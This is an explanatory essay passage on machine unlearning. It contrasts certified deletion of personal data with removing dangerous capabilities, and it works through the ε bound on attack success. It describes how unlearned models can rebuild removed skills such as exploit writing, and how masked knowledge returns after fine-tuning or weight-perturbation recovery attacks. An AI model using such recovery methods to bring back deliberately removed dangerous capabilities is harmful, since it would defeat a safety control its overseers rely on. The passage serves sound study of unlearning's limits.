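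By these definitions, all the certificates for deleted records concern untraining. The owner of VaultGemma, for example, can untrain any single training sequence without changing the model. But the model may have learned a fact that appears in thousands of sequences, and removing that fact would require changing the model substantially.

The two goals coincide if the owner finds and deletes every example of the behaviour, but owners rarely can. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only part of the corrupted data. Even if the owner found every example, the deletion request could be too large to certify. The proportional theory for a single Newton step covers fewer than about 32 deletions from a million records.

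Retraining without every explicit example may still leave a dangerous skill in place. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that models can rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge, for example by using basic programming concepts to write a security exploit. A retrained model would also have learned those concepts, and if it could use them to write the exploit, a model certified at ε = 0 would write it just as often.

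Deleting the harmless knowledge too would damage legitimate uses. It could also weaken safety, since a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may miss them in new code. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that some general abilities fall outside their definition. Many different examples can teach an image model to detect edges, for instance, so there may be no natural set to leave out.

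The goal also determines which tests make sense. A model can pass a membership inference test for every document in the forget set and still answer dangerous questions, because it learned the same material from other documents. In some experiments on language models, nobody knows whether the forget set was part of the training data.

### The case for a certificate

These objections mostly don't apply to personal data. Someone who asks a company to delete their medical record wants the record's influence removed, and has no claim on what the model learned about the disease from other patients. Such a request calls for a model close to one trained without the record. Barez and colleagues, despite their doubts about capability control, call privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning, because the owner can identify exactly what to remove.

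Ordinary tests can also miss knowledge that remains after unlearning. Barez and colleagues report that many methods mask knowledge without eliminating it, and that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless, unrelated data can bring it back. Recovery from unrelated data is stronger evidence of a remaining trace than fast relearning from the deleted material, which can teach the knowledge again.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such traces by changing the weights slightly. They added small perturbations to one class of CIFAR-10 images to make them hard to learn from, then used several methods to remove that class from trained networks. Next, they ran recovery attacks that changed the weights by a distance of 0.4 and measured accuracy on clean images of the class. For networks treated with gradient ascent or influence functions, which estimate a record's effect on the weights, accuracy was far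 from the retrained network's. Only fine-tuning kept it close.

A certificate covers attacks of this kind even if nobody has tried them. Suppose that an attack succeeds on a retrained model with probability α. If the attacker has only the final weights and information that does not depend on the forget set, the definition of certified unlearning limits its success on the unlearned model to

e^ε · α + δ.

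Zhang and colleagues use the closeness between certified and retrained models to bound how much forgotten knowledge small weight changes can recover.

The strength of this argument depends on ε. If an attack succeeds on 1% of retrained models, the limit is about 2.7% at ε = 1, but above an ε of about 4.6 it exceeds 100% and rules out nothing. The certificates for ViT-Tiny, at ε = 30 and 50, are far above that, so they give no useful protection against such an attack. Sharding and adapters achieve ε = 0, where the argument is strongest, but only for data that the owner kept separate from the start.
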